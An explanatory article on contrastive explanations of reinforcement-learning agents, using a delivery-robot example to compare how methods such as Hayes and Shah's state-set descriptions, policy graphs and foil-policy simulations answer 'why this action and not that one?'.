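# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's policy in words: contrastive answers to "why this action and not that one?"

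## What it means to ask a trained agent "why this action and not that one?"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. Each action earns a numerical reward or penalty, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward. Engineers have used the method to build game players, robot controllers and driving systems. Training usually produces a neural network that turns a description of the current situation into an action, without giving reasons. Explaining why the agent turned left, for example, requires additional software, and the field that develops it is called explainable reinforcement learning. Some of its methods draw heat maps or replay clips, and others produce sentences. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) identify "why?" and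 "why not?" as the most relevant questions for people with no training in the subject.

### The task, the policy and the Q-value

A delivery robot, for example, has to carry a parcel to a customer and can take either of two routes. The long way takes 5 steps, and the short way, which runs past a canal, takes 3. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for a delivery. When there is ice, it has a 10% chance of falling into the canal on the second step of the short way, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the run.

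Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines with the usual five parts. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. A state is the information that describes the agent's situation at one moment (here, where the robot stands and whether the path is icy). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; the 10% is one of these probabilities. A reward function gives the numerical rewards. A discount factor from 0 to 1 shrinks rewards more the later they come; the robot's is 1, so its rewards don't shrink. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

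A policy is the learned rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of actions, in each state. Many agents arrive at their policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

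The sum runs over every possible next state *s′* and weights each by its probability *p*. The brackets contain the immediate reward *r* and the value of the best action from *s′*, multiplied by the discount factor *γ*. One can calculate these values by working backwards from the end of a route. On the icy short way, the last step is worth 20 − 1 = 19. The step before it leads there nine times in ten and into the canal otherwise, so it is worth 0.9 × (19 − 1) + 0.1 × (−50 − 1) = 11.1. The opening step subtracts another 1, which leaves 10.1. The long way involves no chance and is worth 20 − 5 = 15.

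| Route | Value when dry | Value on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Long way (5 steps) | 15 | 15 |
| Short way (3 steps) | 17 | 10.1 |

A robot that has learned these values takes the long way only on ice. A small risk of falling is enough to make it do so, because the two routes are equally good when the chance of a fall is 2 in 69, or about 2.9%.

### Why "it had the highest Q-value" is a poor answer

Suppose someone sees the robot set off the long way on an icy morning and wants to know why. The answer "the long way had the highest Q-value" is true but explains almost nothing, because this robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The same answer would fit everything it does, including its mistakes.

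Adding the rejected number helps a little, because "15 against 10.1" at least concerns this particular choice. But the questioner still has to guess what makes up the gap of 4.9, because the totals don't show it. The ice lowers the short way's value by 6.9 (5 for the expected penalty of a fall and 2 for the lost delivery, less 0.1 for the last step, which the robot doesn't take if it falls), and the long way's two extra steps narrow the gap by 2. The units are also a problem. As Cruz and colleagues point out, Q-values have a meaning within the reward function, which an engineer wrote, and not necessarily in the world where the robot works. A bystander may learn nothing from a value of −0.181, even if it is the best one available.

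Some people who know machine learning do find answers that quote Q-values useful. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which people saw four robot tasks, each with a question and an answer, and rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10. Some answers quoted Q-values and others the probability of success, as in "65.6% probability of reaching the green position". The researchers kept 183 participants after excluding those who had rushed. The 84 who rated their own machine-learning expertise at 2 or below gave the Q-value answers 1.94 on average and the probability answers 7.56. The 22 who rated theirs at 8 or above gave 7.33 and 8.36. That second group was small, and the survey never required participants to use the explanations.

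The novices also preferred answers to "why did you not do that?" over answers to a bare "why?", by 7.88 to 7.25 for probabilities and 2.50 to 1.38 for Q-values. The experts slightly preferred answers to the bare "why?". The differences are small, but the novices' preference is what a large body of work in philosophy and psychology would predict.

### The implied "rather than"

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, starts his *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) from the idea that to explain an event is to give its cause. But any event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* considers a famine in India. A peasant there may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official cites the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right, because they are answering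 different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries. In such questions, Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil", and these terms are still used.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to explain a fact against a foil, a cause of the fact must be one that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, since he had good friends at Oxford too. Lipton thought this test was too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still count as a cause of the one trip and not of the other, but it would no longer explain the choice.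 Lipton therefore requires an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. Later authors call this the Difference Condition.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's choice. The robot took the long way partly because it leads to the customer, but the foil, the short way, leads there too, so that reason doesn't explain why the robot chose one over the other. The contrastive answer is that the long way stays clear of the canal.

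Lipton's model works most smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, and he admits it is hard to say what "corresponds" to what when the foil never happened. This matters more for agents than for famines, because an action the robot did not take never happened. One solution is to compare today with a similar real case. Yesterday was dry and the robot went the short way, so the difference between the two mornings is the ice. Lipton thinks people often do this, using the actual case as a surrogate for the hypothetical one that interests them. The other solution is to use a simulation or a model to work out what would have happened if the robot had gone the short way today. The difference is then in the results, and the answer is the risk of a fall. Both answers are correct, and much of the difference between methods for explaining agents is in which one they give.

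Psychologists reached a similar view by studying ordinary conversation. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People treat what the event and its implied alternative share as background, and cite what differs between them as the explanation. For example, the United States would not have dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 if the two countries had not been at war. But people don't cite the war to explain why it used atomic bombs rather than conventional weapons, because the countries were at war in either case.

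*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this literature to computer scientists with a survey of more than 250 publications from the social sciences. Miller sees a practical advantage in contrastive questions. A full explanation of why a program labelled an image "beetle" would have to list everything that makes a beetle, but six legs are enough to explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider". Miller also criticises most systems that accept contrastive questions for giving one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil, which leaves the person to find the difference. The answer "15 against 10.1" has this fault. He also reports that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. The high ratings for probabilities in the robot survey are in slight tension with this finding but do not quite contradict it, because the only alternative the survey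 offered was Q-values, not causes.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, argue that not every why-question has a foil. In their view, people ask for a contrast when something surprises them. Someone who is merely curious how a thing fits into the world wants an unbroken causal chain and has no particular alternative in mind. That seems to describe an engineer who wants to know how the robot works. The bystander who expected the robot to take the short way was surprised and has a specific alternative in mind.

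### Finding the foil

The bystander may well ask only "why did it go that way?" without naming the alternative they have in mind, called the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" with the answer "because she was hot." That answer works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because her being hot would explain that equally well.

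*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how people infer the foil behind a why-question, using 15 short scenes and 200 participants. One group read a why-question about each scene and chose the foil they thought the questioner had meant. Three other groups judged the alternatives by how likely each had seemed beforehand, how close it was to what happened, or whether it could have happened instead. This last judgement, made with the outcome already known, correlated best with the chosen foils (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation). Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, but two smaller models did so in only 6 and 5.

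A program can also avoid guessing which foil the questioner has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that run on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and defines a valid foil as something the agent did not do but could have done instead of the action being explained. When the questioner names no foil, the method pools the explanations for all the valid ones. This is easy for the robot, which had only one other route. With twenty possible actions, the pooled answer could become almost as long as the full list of causes that contrastive explanations are meant to avoid.

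### Questions that look alike

A contrastive question is about different actions in the same situation, as in "Given this ice, why did the robot go the long way and not the short one?" In a counterfactual question, the situation varies instead, as in "What would have to change for the robot to go the short way?" Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define counterfactual explanations this way, as advice on what to change in the input so that the output changes. Miller describes the distinction in causal terms, with a foil as an alternative to the effect and a counterfactual as an alternative to the cause.

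The literature often confuses contrastive questions with counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes the confusion, and *TREX* (2026) is an example of it, describing counterfactual methods as those that address why an agent chose one action over another. The 2022 robot survey also classifies its "why not?" answers as counterfactual. The distinction matters because an answer to one question can leave the other unanswered. "If the path were dry, it would go the short way" fully answers the counterfactual question, but the bystander still doesn't know why ice is a problem. "The short way risks a fall" answers the contrastive question, but the bystander can't tell from it how small the risk would have to be before the robot changed its route.

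Questions also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one action in one state, and a global one covers the whole policy. Local questions matter most when a generally competent agent does something terrible once; *STACHE* (2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that turns into a wall. A whole policy can also have a foil. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compare a policy with one the user already knows, and give the agent's action only in the states where the two disagree. For example, a user who knows a robot that always goes the short way would be told only what the delivery robot does differently on ice. Habits fall between a single action and the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of all requests. Nothing is wrong with any one playing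 of the song, so asking about a single action would not reveal the habit.

In machine learning, "contrastive" also describes a training objective, unrelated to foils in an answer, that pulls matching pairs of examples together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. VisionMask, which Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) present in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, is contrastive in this sense. It is built for agents that see images, and it produces one mask per action, a map of which pixels count towards that action. Training rewards a mask if the agent, shown only the highlighted pixels, still picks the action it originally chose, and uses the masks for the other actions as the mismatched pairs. Zuo, Khan and colleagues pose the question "why this action instead of that one?", but VisionMask outputs a set of highlighted regions, so a person still has to look at them and put the difference into words.

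### Matching the action and matching the reason

An explanation of an agent can be right in two ways. Behavioural fidelity is how often the actions the explanation implies match the actions the agent takes. This is easy to measure; Narayanan and colleagues, for instance, kept only decision trees that gave the correct action in at least 99% of the states they tested. Process faithfulness is whether the stated reason actually produced the action inside the agent.

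Suppose the city lights an orange lamp by the canal whenever ice forms, and the robot's network has learned to respond to the lamp and ignore the ground. "It takes the long way because the path is icy" is then a false account of how the network works, but it predicts the robot's route perfectly, so the error stays hidden until the bulb fails. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds that methods which summarise a policy by grouping similar states typically lack any formal check on how closely the summary reflects the real decision process. The term "faithfulness" can also mislead. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* lists under it a test of behaviour, the share of cases in which the masked image leads to the same action as the full one. Some explanations do not attempt process faithfulness. If an explanation says why a decision is good but makes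 no claim about how the agent reached it, Miller calls it a justification.

### Five kinds of answer

Methods differ in how they explain why the robot took the long way and not the short one. One family describes the situations in which the agent takes each action, so the answer is that the robot takes the long way when the path is icy and the short way when it is dry. Another gives the expected results, such as a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the canal on the short way, and two more steps but a certain delivery on the long way. A causal model of the task links the situation to the result, since ice makes a fall possible and a fall prevents the delivery. A generator trained on the spoken reasons of human players produces a rationale that a person might have given in the robot's place, such as "it looked slippery, so I played it safe". A large language model can also write an explanation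 based on a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree trained to copy the robot's choices.

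## Explaining by the situations in which the agent acts

Someone who works beside a robot mostly needs to know what it will do and when. A gardener who looks after the canal path, for example, wants to know on which mornings the delivery robot will come past. The explanation "It takes the long way when the path is icy" is enough, and the gardener could work it out by watching the robot for a winter, without knowing anything about its neural network or Q-values.

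The best argument for explaining an agent by the situations in which it acts is that a good enough record of its behaviour will contain the pattern in its actions, whatever kind of program chooses them. Such a description is also easy to check, because it implies an action for every situation it covers, and a single case in which the agent does something else proves it wrong.

Hayes and Shah (2017) implemented the idea in software in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They note that teamwork depends on shared expectations, and that a co-worker who can read a robot's code may still not learn from it how the robot will behave, particularly if the controller came from statistical training. Their software answers three kinds of question: "When do you do this?", "What will you do when…?" and "Why didn't you do that?" The third is contrastive and names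 its foil.

### From a log to a sentence

An engineer first marks the variables in the robot's program that describe its state and the functions that count as actions. The software logs both while the robot works, then uses the log to build a model of which actions the robot takes in which states.

A bystander can't use the raw log, because a state may be just a list of coordinates and sensor readings. The engineer therefore also supplies predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, with a phrase for each result. One predicate for the delivery robot could test a surface sensor's reading, with the phrases "the path is icy" and "the path is dry". Another could test the weight on the robot's tray, with the phrases "I am carrying a parcel" and "I am not carrying a parcel". These two predicates sort all the robot's states into four kinds, however many sensor readings there are.

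Each question has to fit one of a few fixed templates, such as "When do you ___?" The software matches the question to a template and looks up the words in the blank in its list of actions. For "When do you take the long way?", it divides the logged states into target states, in which the robot took the long way, and non-target states, which are all the others. It then looks for a short combination of predicates that is true of every target state and false of every non-target state. This combination is called the state-set description, and the phrases that belong to its predicates fill the blank in an answer template.

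To answer "What will you do when the path is icy?", the software works in reverse, from situation to action. It turns the phrase "the path is icy" back into its predicate, finds the logged states that satisfy it, and reports the actions the robot took in those states.

### Shortening the formula

Suppose the delivery robot also makes trips without a parcel, to collect returns, and earns 5 instead of 20 when it arrives. Its best routes stay the same, so a log of its choices at the point where the two routes part looks like this:

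| Path icy? | Carrying a parcel? | Code | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11 | Long |
| Yes | No | 10 | Long |
| No | Yes | 01 | Short |
| No | No | 00 | Short |

The target states are the first two rows. Written out as a Boolean formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", they are

$$(\text{icy}\wedge\text{parcel})\;\vee\;(\text{icy}\wedge\neg\,\text{parcel})$$

Putting this formula directly into words would give a correct but absurd sentence: "I take the long way when the path is icy and I am carrying a parcel, or when the path is icy and I am not carrying a parcel."

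To shorten it, Hayes and Shah use the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the simplest formula that fits a table of ones and zeros. The algorithm looks for two target rows that differ in exactly one place, here 11 and 10. The robot takes the long way whichever digit is in that place, so the algorithm replaces both rows with a single pattern, 1–, where the dash stands for either digit. It keeps combining patterns until no two can be combined. A larger table usually leaves several patterns, and a second stage picks the smallest set that still covers every target row. The answer template joins these with "or".

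Here only 1– is left, which stands for "icy, with or without a parcel". The software looks up the phrase for this pattern and completes the sentence: "I take the long way when the path is icy."

The answer's accuracy depends on which situations the log covers. Some combinations of predicates may never have occurred, and the algorithm usually counts each of these as a situation where the agent takes the action or one where it doesn't, whichever makes the formula shorter. Suppose the robot carried a parcel on every icy trip in the log and on no dry one. "When the path is icy" and "when I am carrying a parcel" would then fit the log equally well. They are also equally short, so the method may return the wrong one.

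A different problem arises if the predicates are too coarse. The robot's two routes are equally good when the chance of a fall is about 2.9%, so on very thin ice, where the chance is 1%, the robot would take the short way. The predicate "icy" applies to both thin and thick ice, so the same code would appear among both the target and the non-target states, and no combination of these predicates could separate them. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measure and repair the method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, and list among its faults that it can give the same condition for two different actions.

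### "Why didn't you take the short way?"

To explain why the robot didn't take an expected action, the software compares the robot's current state with nearby states in which it does take that action. On an icy morning with a parcel on the tray, the current state is 11. The bystander expected the robot to go the short way, which it does in states 01 and 00. State 01 is closer because it differs from 11 in only one predicate, the ice, while 00 differs in two. The software therefore answers, "I didn't take the short way because the path is icy. I take the short way when the path is dry."

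Comparing only with nearby states keeps the answer short. A comparison with 00 alone would add the parcel to the answer, although the parcel has no effect on the route. For a robot with dozens of predicates, a distant state might differ from the current one in the time of day, the battery level and the position of every door, and most of these differences would be irrelevant. In Lipton's account, a real case stands in for a foil that never happened, and the nearby state serves as that case.

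What counts as "nearby" depends on the predicates, and what the software finds there depends on the log. *STACHE* doesn't use a log. Instead, it starts from the current state, changes one factor at a time by the smallest possible step, and runs the policy on each altered state. The search continues outwards from every state where the action stays the same and stops wherever the action changes. This finds the smallest change that would alter the action, and the result is exact at least for a deterministic policy with a manageable number of discrete states.

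In a simulated taxi task, a fully trained agent that had reached its passenger chose "pick up" in a region of 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action to driving. When the same agent was on its way to a passenger, it chose "south" across a region of 125 states. *STACHE* displays its results as maps, not sentences, but they could easily be turned into sentences such as "I would not pick up if the passenger were somewhere else."

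### Trying it on different controllers

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their software on several kinds of controller. Some were trained by reinforcement learning, using either a table of values or a deep neural network, and others followed conditional rules.

The question "Why didn't you?" is well suited to finding faults because the answer identifies the condition that failed. Suppose a robot inspects parts on a conveyor belt, and its camera stops registering them. If an operator asks why it didn't inspect the last part, the robot would reply that it had detected none. The operator, who can see the part on the belt, then knows to check the camera. This requires no programming knowledge, and Hayes and Shah claim fault diagnosis by non-experts as one use of their system.

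Comparing the generated descriptions with experts' descriptions would be a more informative check for a rule-based robot than for a neural-network agent. An expert can read the correct answer directly from the robot's rules, so a match would mean that the software had recovered those rules from behaviour alone. Because nobody can read a neural network that way, the expert would also be summarising the agent's behaviour from outside, and a match would show only that the software and the expert had found the same pattern.

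Hayes and Shah showed that software can produce such sentences for quite different controllers. They ran no user study, so they didn't test whether a co-worker who hears the sentences can better predict what the robot will do.

### Policy graphs

A state-set description covers one action at a time, so the gardener can learn from it when the robot will take the long way but not what the robot will do after that. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes the whole policy with an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. Each arrow is an action that leads from one group to another, labelled with its probability. A reader can follow the arrows to see what the agent is likely to do next.

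Their algorithm first groups the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them. It then splits each group on whichever yes-or-no feature matters most, and repeats this until no remaining feature matters much. The importance of a feature *f* in a group is

$$I_f=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is absent and present, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of the group that those states make up. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there.

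Measuring importance by value can split a group of states even when the agent acts the same way in all of them. The delivery robot's long-way group contains icy states with a parcel, worth 15, and icy states without one, worth 0. If the two are equally common, the parcel's importance has a magnitude of 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. Topin and Veloso suggest using the smallest gap in value between the agent's best and second-best action as the threshold for splitting. That gap is 2 for this robot, so the algorithm would split the group. The short-way group splits for the same reason, and the graph ends up with four nodes, whereas the Boolean formula needed only one condition. Topin and Veloso chose value because it is already available from most trained agents, but their method accepts other measures.

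The splits that produced a node also give conditions that a recorded state meets if and only if it belongs to that node. In one example, a simulated manufacturing task, a node contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and in those states the agent makes item 1. In a version of the task with 15 items and 2¹⁵ states, the algorithm was given a tenth of the non-terminal states and was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. Given 80% of the states, it was right 98.7% of the time. The graphs also stayed small as the task grew to more than a billion states. Predictions several steps ahead became less accurate when actions had random results, because the graph treats every state in a node as if it led to the same places with the same probabilities.

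The nodes in these graphs are labelled with code numbers. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) label them with sentences instead in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. Their method, CAPS, clusters at most 500 recorded time steps into groups and describes each group using predicates supplied by the user. It includes a predicate whenever it is true in a large enough share of the group's states, instead of using the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The user also puts predicates that can't be true together, such as "moving left" and "moving right", into sets, and CAPS joins the predicates within a set with "or". It joins other predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated.

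Liu and colleagues compared the resulting labels with those from Hayes and Shah's method on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The older method produced no explanation for one group of states. They suspect this happens because a single exceptional state can rule out a predicate, which becomes more likely as the log grows. For another group, the older method gave only "Cart is moving left", while CAPS also described the pole and the cart's position. But in CAPS's label for the first group, the cart "is either moving left or right", which rules out very little. A threshold guarantees a sentence, but some sentences will contain almost no information, and others will be false for a minority of the states they describe.

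In Mountain Car, another standard exercise, an underpowered car has to roll back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. Liu and colleagues showed online workers a scene from the task and a policy graph, and asked them which node matched the scene and what the car would do next. Workers got both right in 70% of answers with the CAPS graph, compared with 16% with an earlier graph that illustrated its nodes with pictures and 3% with Topin and Veloso's graph. Neither of the other graphs had words on its nodes, so the experiment mostly shows that people need labels they can read. It is weaker evidence about which way of grouping the states is best.

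### Several agents at once

The number of possible situations grows very quickly when several agents work together. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) extends Hayes and Shah's three questions to teams. Its main example is a search-and-rescue task for one drone and two ground vehicles, in which the drone and a ground vehicle must work together to rescue the victim.

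They first tried the original method on the team as a whole. The resulting explanation was that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the explanation omits what a teammate would want to know, that the drone needs help.

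Their remedy is to filter using domain knowledge, which specifies the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to each action. The algorithm ignores the rest. The filtered answers include the condition that a second robot must also detect the victim. Filtering also saves time. With four robots in search and rescue, the unfiltered method had not answered a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered one took about 31 milliseconds. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered method took 3.9 seconds.

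In a study with 116 participants, people who read the filtered explanations answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions about the robots correctly, compared with 2.3 for those who read the unfiltered ones. Part of this large difference arose because the designers had built into the filter the fact that a rescue takes two robots, which is the sort of fact the original method failed to find in the log. The result is good evidence that people benefit from hearing about cooperation, but weaker evidence that the method can discover it.

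A user may also ask about the order of events, for example why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and leave the fire for robot II to put out by itself. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) present a program that translates such a question into a logical formula and searches a model of the team's recorded behaviour for a run that fits it. If it finds none, it simulates more runs from the most promising points, in case the record was incomplete. If there is still no match, it finds the first step that fails and applies the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to the states in which the team does complete that step. It describes the difference in a sentence, corrects the step in the user's plan, and repeats the check until the whole plan is feasible, so the user learns every reason why the plan fails, not just the first.

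One of the resulting explanations is that "fighting the fire must be completed before removing the obstacle". The word "must" is stronger than the evidence, because the model contains only what these robots did under this policy. The program would produce the same explanation if the task didn't require this order and the robots had merely learned to deal with fires first.

In the user study, 88 people answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with a baseline. The baseline reported only the first failure in a plan, and some questions required knowing the second, so the study's design partly explains the baseline's low score.

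The 2022 and 2023 methods assume a single joint policy with a view of everything. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with agents that each act on their own observations. Without a shared clock, the records may not show whether one agent finished its task before or after another finished a different one. The method draws a diagram of the orderings that are certain and marks the others as uncertain. Its explanations use "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the rest; for example, task B may need to be complete before two agents can do task C.

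The baseline applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and pooled the answers. For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, the pooled answer contained 54 conditions, while the new method gave 9 certain and 2 uncertain ones. In a user study, the 21 participants answered more questions of all three kinds correctly with the new explanations. But for four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the new method returned 153 conditions, all of them uncertain, an answer that reflects the uncertainty accurately but that nobody could use.

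### The cost of more predicates, and who chooses them

One objection to the original method is its computing time. With *n* predicates there are 2ⁿ kinds of state and 3ⁿ possible patterns for the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to consider, because each place in a pattern can hold a one, a zero or a dash. Two predicates give 9 patterns, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. In a team, every robot has its own copy of each predicate, so three robots with six predicates each need eighteen places.

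These are worst cases, and a trained agent usually visits only a small part of the possible states. Filtering out irrelevant predicates also reduces the problem, but the filter needs someone who knows the task. CAPS replaces exact minimisation with a threshold, and the clustering method of Terra and colleagues needs computation that grows only in proportion to the number of predicates, but neither guarantees that the description fits every recorded state.

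Long answers would still be hard to read even if they were computed faster. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, object that in larger problems the overview of predicates and actions becomes too big to understand. The unfiltered method answered a "when" question about four warehouse robots in a little over three seconds, but the answer had twelve clauses. Answers would probably become too long for a person to follow well before the formula became too large to compute. This is less of a problem for questions about a single decision, because a comparison with nearby states needs only the predicates that differ.

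A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to write the predicates, and an explanation can't mention anything that has no predicate. Suppose again that the delivery robot's network responds to the orange lamp by the canal and ignores the ground. If the engineer supplied "icy" and "carrying a parcel" but nothing about the lamp, the software will report the ice, however much data it has. If the engineer supplied predicates for both the ice and the lamp, the log still can't show which one the network responds to, because they always appear together. Running the policy on an altered state, with ice but no lamp, would show which. *STACHE* makes this kind of test, but only on factors that a user has defined.

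Liu and colleagues treat the hand-made vocabulary partly as an advantage, because users who choose their own predicates get answers about what concerns them. Terra and colleagues instead train a small decision tree on each feature to automatically find the thresholds at which the agent's choice of action tends to change. This method could find that a certain reading of the surface sensor matters, but it would label the reading "low", and someone would still have to tell the bystander that a low reading means ice.

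### What the agent does, and why

Van der Waa and colleagues also raise the most fundamental objection. They argue that Hayes and Shah's method describes what the agent does but not why, because it gives the user correlations between states and actions without explaining the policy in terms of rewards or the actions' consequences.

Part of this charge can be answered. The ice meets Lipton's standard for explaining why the robot took a different route today than yesterday, provided that the ice is a cause and not just a correlate. A log alone can't establish that the ice causes the policy to switch routes, but changing only the ice and checking whether the policy switches can. This explanation is enough for the gardener, who only wants to know when to expect the robot.

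This kind of explanation serves the bystander who expected the short way less well. "I didn't take the short way because the path is icy" is worded as a contrastive answer but gives only counterfactual information. *STACHE* openly makes the same substitution when it answers "Why not another action?" with the smallest change of state that would change the action. A listener who knows about ice and canals will supply the missing reason without noticing. The condition explains very little to a listener without such background, as with the Mountain Car agent that stops accelerating high on the left slope.

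Liu and colleagues seem to have noticed this gap, because they add to each node of their graph the number of steps the agent still needs and its probability of failing. They also force the agent to take a different action at critical points and record what follows. These additions describe results, and they require information that an ordinary log may not contain. A well-trained delivery robot never takes the short way on ice, so its log contains no falls, and the bystander could not learn from it what the robot is avoiding. To find out, someone would have to send the robot along the icy canal path, even if only in a simulation.

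## Explaining by the expected results of each action

In a simulation, the delivery robot falls into the canal on about a hundred of a thousand trips along the icy canal path, and on none of a thousand trips the long way. For a bystander who expected it to go the short way, these falls explain most of why it took the long way.

The robot's reward function has no term for ice, so ice affects its choice only because of what tends to happen on it. The main reason to explain an agent by expected results is that an agent trained to maximise reward chooses actions for what follows from them. A good answer should therefore compare what follows from the fact with what follows from the foil.

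People explain each other's behaviour in much the same way. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour concern intentions. But researchers have built relatively few such explanations for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works on expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining an action. Of the 31, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards.

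### Turning the foil into a policy

Van der Waa and colleagues objected that Hayes and Shah's sentences leave out the "why", and proposed to supply it by simulation. Their method, like Hayes and Shah's, uses classifiers to turn a raw state into concepts such as "next to a wall". Given a situation and an action, a second translation gives the probability of each outcome on a list, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. The engineer can mark outcomes as good or bad so that the final sentence presents them differently. The agent still learns from raw states and rewards, so this vocabulary of concepts and outcomes doesn't affect its behaviour.

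The foil is harder to handle because it can be a whole course of action rather than a single move. In their example, an agent has to cross a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

The simple approach of forcing the foil's first move and then letting the agent carry on as usual can produce an explanation that doesn't answer the question. If the delivery robot could turn round after one step on the canal path, it would, because going back to take the long way is then worth more than going on over the ice. The simulated robot would step onto the path, step off again and arrive two steps late. "I didn't take the short way because it would have added two steps" correctly describes this detour, but the bystander was asking about following the short way to the end.

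Van der Waa and colleagues therefore build a complete policy for the foil by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Here *Q*ₜ is the agent's learned values, *Q*ᵢ is the bonus for the actions in the user's question, and the foil policy acts on their sum, *Q*_f. For a robot that can turn round, the learned values at the fork are 15 for the long way and 13 for stepping onto the canal path. One step along the canal path, they are 14 for turning back and 11.1 for going on. A bonus of 3 for the canal path at both points raises its values to 16 at the fork and 14.1 one step later. Both now exceed the alternatives, so the robot takes the canal path and stays on it, as the foil requires.

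The method learns the bonus in simulation from artificial rewards, which get smaller as the robot moves away from the state the user asked about. Each reward has the weight

$$w=e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where *d* is the distance from that state and *σ* sets how far the foil extends. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of *σ* and about 0.0001 at 3*σ*, where the robot is back on its own policy. This suits the bystander's question, which was about one trip and not about a robot that always prefers canal paths. A separate discount factor for the bonus controls how strictly the robot keeps to the foil. At zero, the robot performs the foil action wherever the bonus is still strong. Near one, it may do something else first if this gives it more chances to perform the foil action later.

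The formula for the artificial rewards is flawed because it subtracts the immediate reward of the learned action from that of the foil action. For the robot, this difference is zero at the fork, where either first step has a reward of −1, and negative on the ice, so the robot would never follow the short way to the end. The bonus has to exceed the gap between the learned action's Q-value and the foil's, as it does in the numbers above.

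### From two simulations to a sentence

The method then runs both policies for a set number of steps through a model of the world, which is either the task's known transition function or a separate model learned from data. It translates the resulting states and actions into concepts and outcomes, then compares those of the two policies. One version keeps only what is unique to the agent's policy, and the other keeps what is unique to either policy. A template turns the result into a sentence about what the agent will mostly do, which situations it will meet, and which good and bad outcomes will follow.

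The answer depends heavily on these choices. When actions have random results, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following either the most probable path or all possible paths. The most probable trip along the icy canal doesn't include a fall, because the robot stays dry nine times in ten. Comparing only the most probable paths would therefore show two successful deliveries, one of them two steps faster, and the robot's choice would look like a mistake.

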